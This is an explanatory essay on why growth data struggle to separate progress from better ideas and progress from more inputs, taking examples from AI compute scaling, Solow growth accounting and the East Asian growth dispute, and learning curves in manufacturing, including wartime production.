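# Separating progress from ideas and progress from inputs in AI forecasting models

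## Ideas, inputs and why growth data confuse them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved partly because developers have used more inputs, above all computing power (compute), and partly because researchers have found methods that get more out of the same compute. Progress is input-driven when it comes from more capital, labour, data or compute with unchanged methods, and insight-driven when it comes from better methods with the same quantity of inputs. Economists have argued for decades over how to divide national growth between these two sources. AI forecasters now face the same problem because they want to know how much AI progress would continue if compute growth slowed.

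The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects the broad trends to last through 2030, but there are reasons to doubt this. The capacity of newly sold AI chips now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs for leading models to reach their longest economic length, about nine months, around 2027. The top laboratories' compute has also been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, which Epoch AI notes gets harder once they hold a much larger share of that supply.

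Forecasters disagree about how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude from their assumptions that halving compute growth would halve the growth of the capability they measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, think frontier progress may slow significantly as it comes to rely on better methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defends the opposite possibility, that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress without additional hardware. Much of the disagreement is about how far past progress depended on compute, which is hard to determine from the historical record.

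### The basic terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given performance, and its growth is algorithmic progress. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. Efficiency by that measure therefore rose 700-fold, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

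Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with five times the compute and methods three times as efficient has fifteen times the effective compute. The factor of three is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

The residual is the measured growth left after subtracting the contribution of measured inputs. If a test score rises by ten points and extra compute accounts for six, the residual is four. Those four points include the effects of everything nobody measured, not just ideas. Epoch AI argues in a newsletter essay that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

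Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that the agent completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of time horizon to training compute is about 0.45, so one per cent more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent.

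A parameter is identified if unlimited data could single out one value for it. A shopper who buys one loaf and one pint of milk every day, and sees only the total on the receipt, can't work out the price of the loaf however many receipts they collect, but could do so after buying two loaves and one pint on a single day.

### One slope, two unknowns

AI forecasters are in much the shopper's position. The simplest model of progress with both inputs and ideas in it is

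performance = a·ln(C) + b·t

where C is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm and t is time in years. The coefficient a gives the points of performance gained when ln(C) rises by one, which takes about 2.7 times the compute. The coefficient b gives the points gained each year at constant compute, and so stands for better methods.

Now let compute grow at a steady rate g, so that ln(C) = ln(C₀) + g·t. Substituting gives

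performance = a·ln(C₀) + (a·g + b)·t

The first term is a constant, so it can be absorbed into the arbitrary zero point of the performance scale. The rest is a straight line with slope a·g + b, and the record determines only that sum, not its two parts separately.

Suppose g is 1.5 a year, which means compute grows about 4.5-fold annually, close to Epoch AI's figure for the frontier. Suppose also that performance rises by 2.6 points a year. Then a = 1 with b = 1.1 fits perfectly, and so does a = 1.73 with b = 0, a world in which methods never improved at all. So does any other pair on the line b = 2.6 − 1.5a. The pairs part ways only when compute growth changes:

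| a | b | Slope at g = 1.5 | Slope at g = 0.75 | Slope at g = 0 | Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.85 | about 40× a year |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.85 | 1.1 | about 3× a year |
| 1.73 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0 | none |

The last column comes from rewriting the model as a·[ln(C) + (b/a)·t]. The term in brackets is the logarithm of effective compute, and b/a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Because b/a divides by a, a modest error in a, the value of compute, causes a very large error in the measured pace of ideas.

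Compute never grows at a perfectly steady rate, so a real dataset can in principle separate a from b, but it does so badly. If ln(C) and time have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error on a is about seven times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The estimate then depends on small departures from the trend, where errors in the compute figures matter most. Those errors can be large, because Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of parameters and training data for the big proprietary models in their dataset. Random error of this kind tends to pull the estimate of a toward zero, so that progress from compute is attributed to time.

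### Three obstacles

The difficulty in the worked example is collinearity, meaning that two explanatory variables move so closely together that nobody can tell their effects apart. Both series rise smoothly. Even a sudden break in the trend of AI capabilities has not separated the effects, because several possible causes changed at about the same time. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that capabilities had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023. The best fit across those three measures gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, their own line, two to three times steeper. But over the same few months developers also scaled up inference compute (the compute spent on running a model) and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

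Endogeneity is a different problem, which arises when the outcome, or some unmeasured cause of the outcome, influences an explanatory variable. More data of the same kind would not fix it, even if compute growth were very uneven. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. A laboratory with a promising new method will also tend to give it a larger training run. A regression that omits the quality of the method will attribute some of its effect to compute, and the estimate of a will be too high.

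Researchers also need compute to find ideas, because they have to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute (the compute spent on research runs) limits the search for better algorithms, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to it. Under that assumption, if all compute growth halves in the middle row of the table, b also halves, from 1.1 to 0.55, and the slope falls to 1.3, the same as in the row where all progress comes from compute. A forecaster who knows a and b precisely could therefore still go wrong by holding b fixed when compute growth changes.

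A dispute in November 2026 over progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, centred on the difficulty of separating ideas from inputs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central finding of an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

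*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's figure for AI's share as 80% and disputes it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to increase their experimental compute in step, and counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a fourfold rise in effective labour alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2.1, while a fourfold rise in both multiplies it by four. Whether to credit AI with the difference depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the extra compute anyway, which can't be determined from growth data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending, for all purposes, at fourfold a year.

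nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in late 2026, that the pace of OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. This suggests a third reading, in which Anthropic's later break might be the same training method taking effect about a year after it did at OpenAI. Outsiders have limited ability to choose between these accounts because Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers remained significantly uncertain.

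The remaining obstacle is that the equation may have the wrong functional form for how ideas and inputs combine. Adding b·t to a·ln(C) assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so that old and new methods give parallel lines on a graph of performance against ln(C). If some innovations save more compute at larger scale, the lines are not parallel, and growth in compute can look like a flow of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that this effect accounts for most of the progress that earlier work attributed to time.

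If the lines are not parallel, algorithmic progress also has no single rate. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares how many times more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance with the factor by which 2024 methods reduce the compute needed for 2020 performance. The two factors are equal if the lines are parallel but can differ otherwise, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The same essay cites work by Erdil and Besiroglu on image recognition, in which the choice of performance threshold could change the estimated halving time of required compute by a factor of ten.

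The value of *a* may not be constant either. Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation separately to smaller and larger models from major developers, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 1.1 in the log-odds of a correct answer among the smaller models, but only 0.47 among the larger ones. These estimates are rough because each group had only 61 models, but choosing one over the other would considerably change a forecast for frontier models.

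### What can break the tie

To separate the two coefficients, researchers need compute to move while methods stand still, or the reverse. They have four main places to look.

Among models from the same year, t barely changes, so differences in performance between small and large models help estimate a, and b follows by subtraction. Compute varies widely. In the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues study, those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. However, the comparison is weakened because large and small models often come from different developers, whose methods also differ.

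Comparing models within one family avoids this problem. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms, and measured how time horizon rose with compute within each family. Subtracting compute's contribution from the overall trend left algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, which shows how sensitive the result is to the estimated effect of compute when only two families supply that estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies similar logic to a broader capability score. It estimates the effect of compute from models with the same training recipe and attributes the remaining rise to better algorithms.

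In a controlled experiment, a researcher can compare the old method with the new one by training both at the same compute. This deals with collinearity and endogeneity because the experimenter sets the compute, rather than a market or manager. However, these experiments are limited in scale. Epoch AI's newsletter essay notes that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while its conclusions reach to 10²³, so they depend on extrapolating the functional form across five orders of magnitude.

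**Input prices.** A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return. Under that assumption, shares of spending show how much each input contributes, without any need to disentangle trends. If a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on compute, a 10% rise in staff raises research effort by 3.3% and a 10% rise in compute raises it by 6.7%. Changes in relative prices can also show how readily firms substitute one input for another. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this for researchers and experimental compute was inconclusive. They add that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

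A sudden cut in chip supply, for reasons unrelated to the state of algorithms, would be close to ideal for separating the effect of compute from that of ideas. American export controls on advanced chips for China have precise dates, but they are a flawed test because they restricted compute less than their text suggests and also gave engineers a reason to improve their methods. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese firms that still obtained restricted chips, and others that used better training tools to get strong models out of weaker chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares activity before and after four of these policy dates, from August 2022 to December 2024, but it measures how often developers copied code repositories, which has no direct bearing on efficiency.

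Each of the following cases uses one or more of these sources of variation. For example, national growth accounts use input prices, and rerunning old software on new machines is close to a controlled experiment.

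## National economies: the Solow residual and the East Asian growth dispute

Economists cannot measure ideas directly, but they know what workers and owners of capital earn. Growth accounting uses those earnings to work out how much each input adds to output.

The method starts from a production function, a formula relating output to inputs:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, and A is output per unit of the two inputs combined, which economists call total factor productivity. The exponents are elasticities, so one per cent more capital raises output by α per cent. They sum to one because the formula assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

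Taking logarithms, and then rates of change over time, gives

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L

where each g is the growth rate of the variable written after it. Rearranging,

g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1−α)·g_L

The growth of A is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as a residual too, but growth accountants can get α from how national income is divided between capital and labor instead of from growth trends.

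That step assumes firms are competitive, so each keeps hiring until one more hour of labour adds output worth the hourly wage, w. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is the extra output from one more hour, multiplied by L/Y. Replacing the extra output with w gives wL/Y, which is labour's share of income. If workers receive 65% of income, 1−α is 0.65 and α is 0.35.

A firm with market power charges more than its costs, and the extra profit doesn't pay for any input. If the firm still minimises its costs, the elasticities equal shares of cost instead of shares of revenue. National accounts rarely separate monopoly profit from the ordinary return on capital, so an economist who sets α at one minus labour's share will give capital too much weight.

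Solow applied the method to the United States in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed seven eighths of the increase to technical change and one eighth to capital. He used "technical change" to mean any shift in the production function. This included better education, because he counted hours of work without adjusting for workers' skills.

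### Singapore and the missing residual

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast after the 1960s that most economists assumed their productivity had also grown exceptionally fast. Young (1994) checked this in *The Tyranny of Numbers* with much more careful measures of inputs. Young sorted workers by sex, age and education and weighted each group by its pay, so that replacing unschooled workers with secondary-school graduates counted as an increase in labour. For capital, Young added up past investment in five types of asset, subtracted depreciation, and set capital's share at one minus labour's.

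The table shows Young's growth rates multiplied by the matching income shares. Figures are percentages per year for 1966–1990 (1966–1991 for Hong Kong), and those for South Korea and Taiwan exclude agriculture.

| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
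| Taiwan | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Singapore's capital grew by 11.5% a year and had a share of 0.53, so it contributed 6.1 percentage points of growth. Labour grew by 5.7% a year with a share of 0.47, so it contributed 2.7. Together the inputs account for slightly more than all of the growth. Young (1995), in the journal version of *The tyranny of numbers*, put Singapore's residual at 0.2% instead, which is still close to zero.

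Reasonable changes in method move the figure by more than that revision did. If all workers are counted equally regardless of pay, and all capital regardless of type, the residual in the 1994 data rises to about 0.7%. If capital's share is instead set at a third, because monopoly profits may inflate the measured share, the residual is about 0.9%. The underlying statistics were also poor. Singapore's 1990 census found 20% more workers than the 1989 labour force survey, which is why Young relied on census years.

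A negative residual is also hard to read as a measure of ideas. Young's estimates for Singapore are 3.9% a year in the late 1960s, −1.6% in the 1970s and −0.7% in the 1980s. The negative figures are more likely to mean that some of the new capital was badly used, or that the statistics overstated its quantity, than that firms lost technical knowledge. Either problem would lower the residual even if methods were improving.

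Krugman, in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), used Young's work to forecast that Singapore's growth would slow. Between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of its population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%, so neither could double again. Krugman compared Singapore with the Soviet Union. Economists had found in the 1960s that growing inputs explained nearly all of the Soviet Union's rapid growth, and they had predicted a slowdown long before it became obvious.

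Krugman's numerical example shows why growth from capital alone slows. Each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 of output a year, and the country invests 20% of its output. If capital earns a 40% return, the first year's $2,000 of investment adds $800 to output, which is 8% growth. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, output has risen to $14,000 at most. Investment is then $2,800, but the return on capital has fallen. If the return is now 30%, the investment adds $840, which is 6% growth. If it is 25%, growth is 5%.

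The argument that growth will slow is strong when growth depends on an input with a clear ceiling, such as the employed share of a population. There is less support for the claim that growth from better methods will last. Krugman reports that Japan's rapid growth came from efficiency as well as inputs, yet its output per head grew by only about 3% a year from 1973 to 1992, well under half the rate of the previous decade. Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the starting date. China's efficiency improved dramatically when measured from 1978, when the country turned towards markets, but only modestly when measured from 1964, before the Cultural Revolution.

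### Accumulation or assimilation

In *The Asian miracle and modern growth theory* (1998; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1999), Nelson and Pack object to dividing growth this way at all. In what they call accumulation theories, a country that invests heavily moves along a production function already available to it. In assimilation theories, its firms must learn to use unfamiliar technology, which takes entrepreneurs willing to risk money on it. In this second account, investment and learning happen together, and neither would achieve much without the other.

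The two groups of theories also treat education differently. In Young's accounts, better schooling adds about one percentage point a year to the growth of labour input. If schooling is valuable largely because it helps workers take up new methods, Young counts part of the assimilation of ideas as growth in labour input.

A related problem appears in a standard growth model. Suppose A grows by 2% a year, α is one third and people save a constant fraction of income. In the long run, capital and output per worker both grow by 3% a year, because better ideas raise income and people invest part of the increase. Growth accounting correctly attributes one point of past growth to capital and two to ideas. But if ideas stopped improving, growth would eventually fall by all three points, so the two-point figure understates the long-run effect of losing new ideas.

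This model doesn't support the case for ideas in Singapore, because with a residual of zero there is no growth in A to encourage investment. Nelson and Pack have to argue that the residual misses some learning, for instance because firms' growing skill kept new investment profitable when its returns would otherwise have fallen. The actual return on capital is therefore important evidence.

### Measuring ideas from wages and returns

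The return on capital provides a second way to calculate the residual. If there are no monopoly profits, all income goes to workers or to the owners of capital, so Y = rK + wL, where r is the payment for using a unit of capital for a year. Taking growth rates and substituting into the formula for the residual cancels the quantities and leaves

g_A = α·g_r + (1−α)·g_w

An economy that produces more from the same inputs must pay more for at least one of them, so productivity growth can also be estimated from the growth in input prices. Economists call this the dual estimate, and they call the usual estimate, which is based on quantities, the primal estimate. The two are equal when the data are consistent.

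Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, compared primal estimates of the Solow residual, which use quantities of output and inputs, with dual estimates, which use wages and returns to capital. The two were similar for South Korea and Hong Kong, but the dual estimate was higher by one percentage point a year for Taiwan and by more than two for Singapore. Adding that gap to Young's estimate raises Singapore's residual from about zero to roughly 2% a year.

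The disagreement is mainly about r, the payment per unit of capital. In Young's data, Singapore's capital grew three points a year faster than output while its share of income stayed about the same, so r must have fallen by about 3% a year, halving over the period. Hsieh found that the return to capital had stayed constant. Replacing the 3% annual fall with no change adds 1.6 points to the residual (3 points times capital's share of 0.53), which is most of the gap. Hsieh concluded that neither controls on financial markets nor taxes on capital income could explain the discrepancy.

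Young had already answered an earlier version of Hsieh's work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998). He argued that Hsieh's data gave results close to the primal estimates once errors in calculation and method were corrected, and that Hsieh's criticisms of the official investment figures were mistaken.

Both sets of data could be right if the assumptions behind the formula are wrong. Fernald and Neiman's *Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (2010) models an economy where some firms have monopoly power and some receive subsidised capital. The two measures can then differ from each other and from the true growth of technology. For example, if monopoly profits shrink as a share of income, wages and payments to capital can rise faster than productivity, so the dual estimate is too high. *Singapore's Productivity Puzzle*, a paper from the country's trade ministry,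 finds that Singapore's dual estimate was also above the primal in 1997–2009, after the years Young studied, with a much smaller difference in Hong Kong.

Singapore's residual could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 2% a year. Even at 2%, inputs would account for three quarters of output growth, which supports Krugman's general point. But output per worker grew by only 4% a year, and a 2% residual would account for half of that.

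### A limit on what one history can reveal

Even perfect data on quantities and prices would not fully separate progress from ideas and progress from inputs. In a factory, for example, machines per worker might double over ten years while the wage of a worker relative to the rent of a machine also doubles. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines replace workers. With unchanged technology, it is the percentage rise in machines per worker that accompanies a one per cent rise in the relative wage. Technical change is biased if it raises what an extra machine adds to output by a different proportion from what an extra worker adds.

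The factory's records fit three accounts of technical change exactly, each with a different value of σ. If σ is 1, doubling the machines per worker would by itself double the relative wage, so technical change was unbiased. If σ is 0.5, machines are a poor substitute for workers and the same doubling would have quadrupled the relative wage, so new technology must have favoured machines enough to halve it. If σ is 2, the extra machines explain a rise of only about 41%, so new technology must have favoured workers.

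In *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978), Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved the general result that a single time series cannot identify both σ and the bias without further assumptions about the form of production. A longer series doesn't help, because the bias can differ from year to year, so each new observation adds a new unknown.

The theorem leaves the year-by-year residual intact, since income shares already reflect whatever mixture of substitution and bias occurred. It matters when someone asks how fast an economy would have grown with unchanged methods. In Young's data, Singapore's capital per effective worker (labour weighted by pay) rose about fourfold over 24 years. A production function with a constant σ and an initial capital share of 0.53 then gives the growth that would have occurred with the technology of 1966:

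| σ | Growth of output per effective worker with 1966 technology | Actual growth | Difference due to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 3.1% | 2.8% | −0.3 points |
| 2 | 3.6% | 2.8% | −0.8 points |

Young's data are therefore consistent with modest technical progress if capital was a poor substitute for labour. In that case, the diminishing returns Krugman described would also set in sooner without new methods.

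Economists can get around the theorem by making additional assumptions. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) tested whether different methods could recover known values of σ and the bias from artificial data, and found that both can be estimated reliably under some conditions. But the accuracy of those estimates depends on whether the production function has the assumed form and technical change follows a regular pattern.

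### Ideas inside machines

Growth accounting also assumes that capital and ideas are separate, but many new ideas reach a firm only when it buys new machines. Economists call this embodied technical change. Suppose a firm replaces its machines every year at the same total cost, and each year's models do 3% more work. An accountant who measures capital by its cost finds no growth in capital and puts the extra output in the residual. One who measures capital by the work the machines can do finds 3% growth in capital and a smaller residual.

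Dale Jorgenson showed in *The Embodiment Hypothesis* (1966) that data on output and inputs cannot distinguish technical change inside machines from technical change outside them. Changing the price index for investment goods turns one into the other. To tell them apart, an economist needs separate evidence on the quality of machines.

In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell measured progress in making equipment by the fall in the price of equipment of a given quality relative to consumer goods. When that price falls, the same productive capacity requires giving up less consumption. They attributed about 60% of postwar growth in American output per hour to this progress. On this reading, much of the growth that ordinary accounts credit to capital came from better ideas about how to build it.

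AI training compute includes progress from ideas in the same way. It is measured in operations, so a faster chip appears as more input even though engineers had to invent it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for just over a quarter of the growth. Even with the same number of chips and the same length of runs, compute would have grown by about 40% a year.

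Spending data give a somewhat different split. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At those rates, spending accounts for about 60% of compute growth, and more compute per dollar accounts for the rest. The comparison is rough because the two trends cover different sets of models, and compute per dollar also depends on chip prices and on how fully developers use their chips.

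Counting operations can also miss some hardware improvements. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic (low-precision calculations) had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster who measures input in 8-bit operations would leave the remaining factor of about 1.8 in the residual, where it would look like software progress.

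## Manufacturing and energy: learning curves against time trends

The cost of making a solar panel or an aircraft can fall for decades. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from making more of the product and how much would have happened anyway.

Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience:

cost = a·X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit and b is the learning coefficient. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Wright found that aircraft became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which corresponds to b = 0.32. Economists call a graph of this relationship a learning curve, and they call the percentage fall in cost per doubling the learning rate.

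Moore's law originally described progress in computer chips. In its generalised form, the cost of any technology falls at a constant rate μ as time passes:

cost = c₀·e^(−μt)

The difference matters when production changes. Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by subsidising extra production, and costs stop falling if production stops. Under the generalised Moore's law, costs would fall at the same rate in either case.

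Cumulative output plays the role here that training compute plays in the AI equation, and time again stands for everything else. These terms correspond only loosely to input-driven and insight-driven progress, because workers who learn on the job also find better methods. A learning curve is meant to isolate the progress that depends on producing more.

### Why both laws fit the same data

Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws are indistinguishable when cumulative output grows exponentially. If X = X₀·e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

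cost = a·X₀^(−b)·e^(−b·g·t)

which is the generalised Moore's law with μ = b·g. If costs also fall at a rate h for reasons unrelated to production, the total rate is b·g + h, and steady growth reveals only that sum.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) checked Sahal's result on 51 products and technologies, from beer to transistors. Over about 40 years, the price of solar panels fell by 12.1% a year and their cumulative output grew by 31.8% a year, both in logarithmic terms. Sahal's formula gives b = 0.121/0.318 = 0.38. Estimating b directly from year-to-year changes also gives 0.38, a learning rate of 23%.

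Annual output is much less regular than these trends, but its booms and slumps do little to help separate the laws, because cumulative output is a sum and smooths them out. If output grows by 10% a year, the total made so far is about ten times the current year's output. A boom that lifts one year's output 20% above trend adds only about 2% to that total.

Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this smoothing. The variance of growth in cumulative output equals the variance of growth in annual output multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the growth rate and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10% growth the multiplier is about 0.05. In their data for methanol, the standard deviation of annual output growth was 8.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for cumulative output. Part of that smoothness comes from a correction to the data. Records rarely begin with the first unit produced,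 so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier output by assuming steady growth. Adding this estimate raises the starting total, which makes later fluctuations in the growth of cumulative output smaller.

Forecasting tests are also inconclusive. Lafond and colleagues repeatedly fitted both laws to a few years of data and forecast the following years. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the actual figures for later output. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier test by Alberth, which used different data and a different method, found learning curves vastly superior.

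Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite earlier work in which performance kept improving exponentially even in technologies where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They take this as a sign that progress doesn't depend on the amount of effort. However, patents are a rough measure of research and don't measure production experience at all.

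### When cheaper products sell more

Falling costs also cause output to grow, because cheaper products sell more. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined this effect with learning in a short model. Let p be the rate at which cost falls and g the growth rate of output:

p = h + b·g

g = ε·p + z

Here h is progress from all sources other than learning, including research and inventions in other industries. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in sales caused by a one per cent fall in price, and z is growth in demand for other reasons, such as rising incomes. The model assumes that prices fall in step with costs. Solving the two equations gives

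p = (h + b·z)/(1 − ε·b)

g = (ε·h + z)/(1 − ε·b)

An economist who fits a simple learning curve to this industry divides p by g, so that

estimated b = (h + b·z)/(ε·h + z)

The estimate is higher than the true b whenever h is positive and ε·b is below one. If ε·b were one or more, every price cut would increase sales, and therefore learning, enough to cause another cut at least as large, and the industry could not grow at a steady rate.

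Suppose h is 1% a year, b is 0.2, z is 4% and ε is 1. Cost then falls by 2.25% a year and output grows by 6.25%. Learning accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the fall in cost, and other progress accounts for one point. Fitting the simple learning curve means attributing the whole fall to learning, which gives a coefficient of 0.36. A forecaster using it would expect each doubling of output to cut costs by 22%, when learning alone would cut them by 13%. Even with no learning, the estimated coefficient would be 0.2.

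Dividing the first equation by g shows that the error is h/g, so it is largest in industries that grow slowly. Neoprene rubber is a likely example from the data of Lafond and colleagues. Its cost fell by 2.1% a year while cumulative output grew by only 1.5%, which gives a coefficient of 1.45. Taken literally, that coefficient means that each doubling of cumulative output would make the rubber 63% cheaper. More plausibly, most of the fall had other causes.

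Adding a time trend to the regression, the obvious remedy, brings back the collinearity. Nordhaus first tried this with US nonfarm productivity from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gave a learning coefficient of 0.28, and adding a time trend raised it to 2.15. Since cumulative output grew by nearly 4% a year, the higher figure implies that learning raised productivity by about 8% a year while something else lowered it by about 7%.

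The second test used 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four had learning coefficients between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible, and the average coefficient was 2.1. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that their correlation with the first set was 0.009. Both tests cover far broader categories than the single aircraft model Wright studied, so they are stronger evidence against this way of measuring learning than against learning itself.

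Overestimating b matters in practice because many energy models use learning curves to choose between technologies. In these models, an extra wind turbine built today makes all later turbines cheaper, and the models subtract that saving from the cost of the extra turbine. Nordhaus calculates that if there is in fact no learning, a model that assumes a coefficient of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% would underestimate the full cost of an extra unit by 39% to 51%.

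Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni (2015), in *Bending the learning curve*, defend a more limited use of learning curves. A modeller who wants to forecast costs may not need to know what causes them to fall, as long as the causes keep moving with output as they did before. They find that such forecasts can leave out causes such as research under some conditions, but that the effect of prices on sales remains a serious problem. Correcting for that effect raised their estimated learning rate for solar panels and barely changed the one for wind, so the bias isn't always upward in practice. The defence does not apply to a slowdown, in which output departs from its old relationship with everything else.

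### War production as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of learning from that of time, economists need output to change sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in the Second World War came close to meeting this condition. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses these changes as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that serves some of the purposes of an experiment.

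The armed forces mostly bought what the fighting required. Price was one of the War Production Board's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but its list of March 1942 left price out and put speed of delivery first. In Nordhaus's model, this means ε was close to zero. Even when price has no effect on sales, a simple learning curve would still credit other progress to learning. The uneven path of production makes it possible to estimate a time trend as well.

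Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling. If large-scale production had been the main reason for the savings, they should have reversed when output fell. Learning and outside progress could both explain the continued savings. Telling them apart requires comparing how fast costs fell when cumulative output was growing quickly with how fast they fell when it was growing slowly.

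Lafond and colleagues did this with three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second combines monthly output of 523 military products with one early and one late figure for the cost of each, partly from a formerly classified handbook. The third has indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. In each, they estimated

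change in ln(cost) = −h − b·[change in ln(X)]

with labour hours in place of cost in the first dataset.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Learning coefficient b | Time trend h, per month | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.22 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Product costs | 0.8% | 0.06 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.4% | 54% |

Averaged over the three datasets, experience and time each account for about half of the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, also describes the two contributions as roughly similar.

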